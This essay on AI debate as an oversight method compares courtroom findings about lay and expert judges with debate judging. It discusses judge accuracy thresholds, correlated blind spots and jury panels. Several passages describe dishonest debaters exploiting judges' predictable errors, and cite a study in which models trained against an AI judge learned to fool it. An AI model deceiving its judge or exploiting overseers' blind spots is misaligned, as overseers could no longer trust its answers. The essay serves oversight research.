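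A fair comparison of lay and expert judges would have to measure accuracy before and after the debate. Suppose lay judges improve from 50% to 70% and experts from 80% to 85%. The experts are still more accurate, but the debate helped the lay judges more. The most useful test would use questions that neither group could answer beforehand, as when an AI system knows more than any human expert. If the experts were still more accurate after the debate, it would be because they were better at following and checking the arguments.

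## Which courtroom findings carry over to AI debates

The court research gives little reason to pay extra for AI debate judges with legal experience. Whether technical training or practice at judging debates would help remains open, because there is little court evidence on either. Some of the more hopeful court results also depend on conditions AI debates lack, such as witnesses with reputations to protect.

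### The argument from analogy

In both a trial and an AI debate, a less informed person decides between two informed parties with opposite interests. In trials, replacing a jury with a judge, or a new judge with an experienced one, has produced little measurable gain in accuracy. By analogy, an AI developer should expect little gain from replacing ordinary debate judges with better ones. This matters in practice because the UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* includes good human input among the conditions for debate to work.

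Most of the court comparisons involve people who differ in legal experience but hardly at all in technical knowledge. Someone recruiting better debate judges would look for numeracy, knowledge of the subject or a record of picking the right side, and courts seldom choose judges for any of these. Even if courts were perfectly analogous to AI debates, the comparisons would therefore support only the conclusion about legal experience.

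### Where AI debates could be easier to judge than trials

Trial judges hardly ever learn which verdicts were wrong, which may be why experience helps them so little, but debate judges can practice on questions with known answers. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, compare judging debates with forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts a year or two later. Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find or train "superjudges" of debates in the same way.

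Training seems able to correct some of judges' mistakes. Michael and colleagues ran debates between people about stories, and in 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. But developers need debate most for questions whose answers nobody knows, and a judge who excels on practice questions may fail on those. Irving and Askell list this as an open problem, and UK AISI still draws on their list for its research agenda.

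Courts also accept some factual errors on purpose because of the standard of proof. A debate judge normally only has to say which answer is more likely to be true, so differences over the standard of proof disappear, along with much of the value of legal training. Those differences could return if developers decide that one kind of error is worse than the other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that approving a wrong answer in training teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

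Lawyers differ in skill, and prosecutors often have more money and better access to evidence than the defense. Michael and colleagues suggest that having the same model argue both sides could remove this imbalance. In the economic models of trials, a sophisticated adjudicator is least needed when the parties are evenly matched and have the same facts, so matching the debaters should reduce the value of a better judge. However, two copies of a model have the same gaps in their knowledge, so if the model would never think of an objection, neither side can raise it.

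Finally, researchers can show the transcript of one debate to hundreds of people, whereas a trial happens only once. They can therefore separate a judge's skill from the difficulty of the case, which court records don't allow. Irving and Askell found a drawback when they tried this informally with debates about theoretical computer science. In the first debate, even the layperson who was present misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed this. Irving and Askell then let one judge ask questions during the debate and showed the finished transcript to others.

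### Where AI debates could be harder to judge

An expert who lies in court risks a perjury charge and a ruined reputation. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the social norms and institutions that restrain people still do not constrain AI systems. As a substitute, the original debate proposal had the judge automatically rule against a debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule, but their judges usually ruled against obvious liars anyway. This sometimes went wrong, because a dishonest debater could persuade the judge that the honest one had lied.

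Other specialists can check a courtroom expert, as Stephen Bustin did when he exposed the Dublin laboratory's faulty measles tests. If an AI system knows more than any human specialist, people will need other AI systems to check it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental barrier limiting AI to human-level ability, and expect supervision to get harder as AI surpasses people by more. A court can also appoint a neutral expert, but Michael and colleagues note that AI debates lack this option. A neutral AI investigator would need training that directly rewards the truth, and nobody knows how to do that when people cannot recognize the truth themselves.

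The experiments so far have tested only modest gaps in knowledge. In the story debates, the debaters' main advantage was having read the text, which takes about half an hour. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed earlier work on simple oversight methods and concluded that its good results probably came partly from knowledge that the people had and the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

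Wider gaps may also make lies harder to refute. Michael and colleagues describe debates about physics puzzles that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran with human debaters in 2020. A dishonest debater could make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but with so many steps that neither could say which one was mistaken. A judge who hears only that there must be a mistake somewhere is in much the same position as a juror whose two experts contradict each other.

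The most worrying difference is how much AI debaters can practice on the judge. A lawyer may appear before the same judge a few dozen times, but an AI system can argue many thousands of debates in training. Michael and colleagues propose training debaters against an AI model that imitates human judges, which would let debaters practice with little of human judges' time.

Google DeepMind researchers tested such training with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). According to a summary by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, models trained against the judge learned to fool it, and adding an opponent reduced the problem. But the researchers still think fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. People may be harder to fool than that judge, but the persuasive styles that Liu and colleagues tested influenced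 human verdicts without such training.

### Does debate need a minimum level of ability?

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow arguments they would never have thought of, and will give up a bias once a debater exposes it. A weak judge may accept whatever fits their bias, so the debater who exploits it wins and the judge ends up further from the truth. If so, debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. Irving and Askell call this "only intuition". They add that the zone between success and failure could be very wide, and that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short.

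*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports the most direct test, in which weaker AI models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, with or without a critic that could dispute the answer. The gains below are in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to identifying right answers and wrong ones.

| Task | Judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Gain from adding a critic |
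|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Opus 4.5 | 29% | 15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 14.0 |

The gains of 14 points or more are statistically significant, and the other two results are not. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) concludes that debate helps when the judge is above a capability threshold. The programming results fit that conclusion, but the logic judges benefited even though they could solve few of the puzzles themselves. So if there is a threshold, it is not a fixed share of problems that the judge can solve.

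According to their paper, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The two judges that did not benefit checked claims much less often once a critic had joined, and summarized its disagreement as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but mock jurors have made a similar mistake by distrusting both experts when the two disagreed.

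Other errors also suggest that a good opponent cannot make up for a judge who does not follow the argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 12 debates about logic problems that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge's faulty logic caused the error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

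People judging debates about stories had less trouble. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), most wrong verdicts in debates came about because the debater with the right answer argued poorly, mainly by choosing bad quotations. The human judges also differed less from one another in accuracy after debates than after consultancies, possibly because almost everyone is skilled enough to judge a question that a well-chosen quotation can settle.

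### Why court data could miss a threshold

Court data might not show a threshold of ability even if one exists, because generalist judges and jurors differ little in the abilities a technical dispute requires. If both groups are below the threshold, comparing them will make ability look unimportant. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

Suppose, for example, that people who can recognize a confounded study are right 90% of the time after hearing both experts, and everyone else guesses. The ability is rare among jurors and judges but common among statisticians:

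| Group | Can recognize a confounded study | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual jurors | 5% | 52% |
| Generalist judges | 10% | 54% |
| Statisticians | 80% | 82% |

Researchers would need nearly 10,000 verdicts each from jurors and judges to have a good chance of detecting the difference between them. The statisticians' much larger advantage would not appear in court records, because statisticians hardly ever decide cases.

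Individual jurors vary widely in ability, and more able mock jurors chose the correct verdict substantially more often, so the small gap between judges and juries does not show that ability is unimportant. But the mock-juror experiment did not compare people's verdicts before and after an adversarial debate, so it cannot show whether debate helps able people and misleads the rest, as the threshold claim predicts. Testing that claim would require judges with a much wider range of ability than courts provide.

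### Mistakes that a debater can look for

A judge who is nearly always right may still be easy to exploit if the mistakes are predictable. In his February 2026 talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris argued that debaters can steer an argument toward a judge's blind spots. The UK AI Security Institute, where he works, had already raised the problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

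Suppose that a dispute breaks down into 50 smaller claims, and that a judge always gets the same 2% of such claims wrong and the rest right. The judge is 98% accurate on claims picked at random, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 is a claim the judge always gets wrong. A dishonest debater who can find that claim will try to make the whole dispute depend on it. Random mistakes are less dangerous, because no claim is a better target than any other and a second hearing will often correct them.

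Voudouris proposes "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge each debate, as a partial remedy. In the same example, a panel's protection depends almost entirely on whether its members have the same blind spots:

| Who decides each claim | Disputes with at least one claim to exploit |
|---|---|
| One judge | 64% |
| Majority of five judges with unrelated blind spots | 0.4% |
| Majority of five judges who have half their blind spots in common | 40% |

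This is a stronger argument for panels here than Condorcet's theorem. Using five judges with unrelated blind spots instead of one raises accuracy on random claims only from 98% to 99.99%, but it removes nearly all the errors that a debater could seek out and exploit. A larger panel cannot remove errors that come from shared blind spots, and Voudouris warns that a jury can even amplify them, as Condorcet's theorem implies.

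Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata develop the argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), and Carro and colleagues tested part of it with AI judges. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. With a mixture of models and personas, the figures were 19% and 26%, so discussion favored the truth. However, the debaters had fixed statements to defend, so the experiment measured how panels do in ordinary debates, not how they do against a debater searching for their weaknesses.

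Asking the same AI model to vote repeatedly offers even less protection. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), AI judges compared pairs of answers without a debate. On one set of questions, the errors in repeated votes by the Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent ones. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46% to 48%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors. Nobody has measured these correlations for people judging AI debates, but choosing people with different training and beliefs seems more promising than adding more people.

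### Sorting the findings

Courtroom findings are most likely to carry over to AI debates when they depend on how people reason, and unlikely to when they depend on legal rules or on who can afford a good lawyer.

| Courtroom finding | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing out a flaw often does not help people who cannot see why it matters | Probably | The difficulty lies in understanding the argument, and AI judges have it too |
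| Probabilities are easier to use as numbers of people | Probably | This helped legal professionals as well as lay people, and debaters can present evidence the same way |
| Extra jurors add little when they make the same mistakes | Probably | The arithmetic applies to any panel |
| Judges do not clearly become more accurate with experience | Probably not | Debate judges can learn the right answers after practice debates |
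| Judges and juries disagree in about a quarter of criminal trials | Probably not | The rate depends on the standard of proof and on which cases reach trial |
| The richer side can find more favorable experts | Probably not | Developers can give both sides the same model and the same resources |
| Competition brings out the facts when both sides have them | Cannot tell | It may fail if a false argument is too long or complicated to refute |
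| Scientific training helps judges notice some flaws in research | Cannot tell | The court evidence is thin, and nobody has properly compared expert and lay judges of the same AI debates |
| Deliberation corrects mistakes about the testimony | Cannot tell | Short online chats did not help people, and results for AI panels depended on who was on them |

"Probably not" means that the court result is weak evidence about AI debates, but the opposite need not be true of them. Experience might also add little to debate judging, as it did in the detective debates, although ordinary debating experience seldom includes learning which side was factually right.
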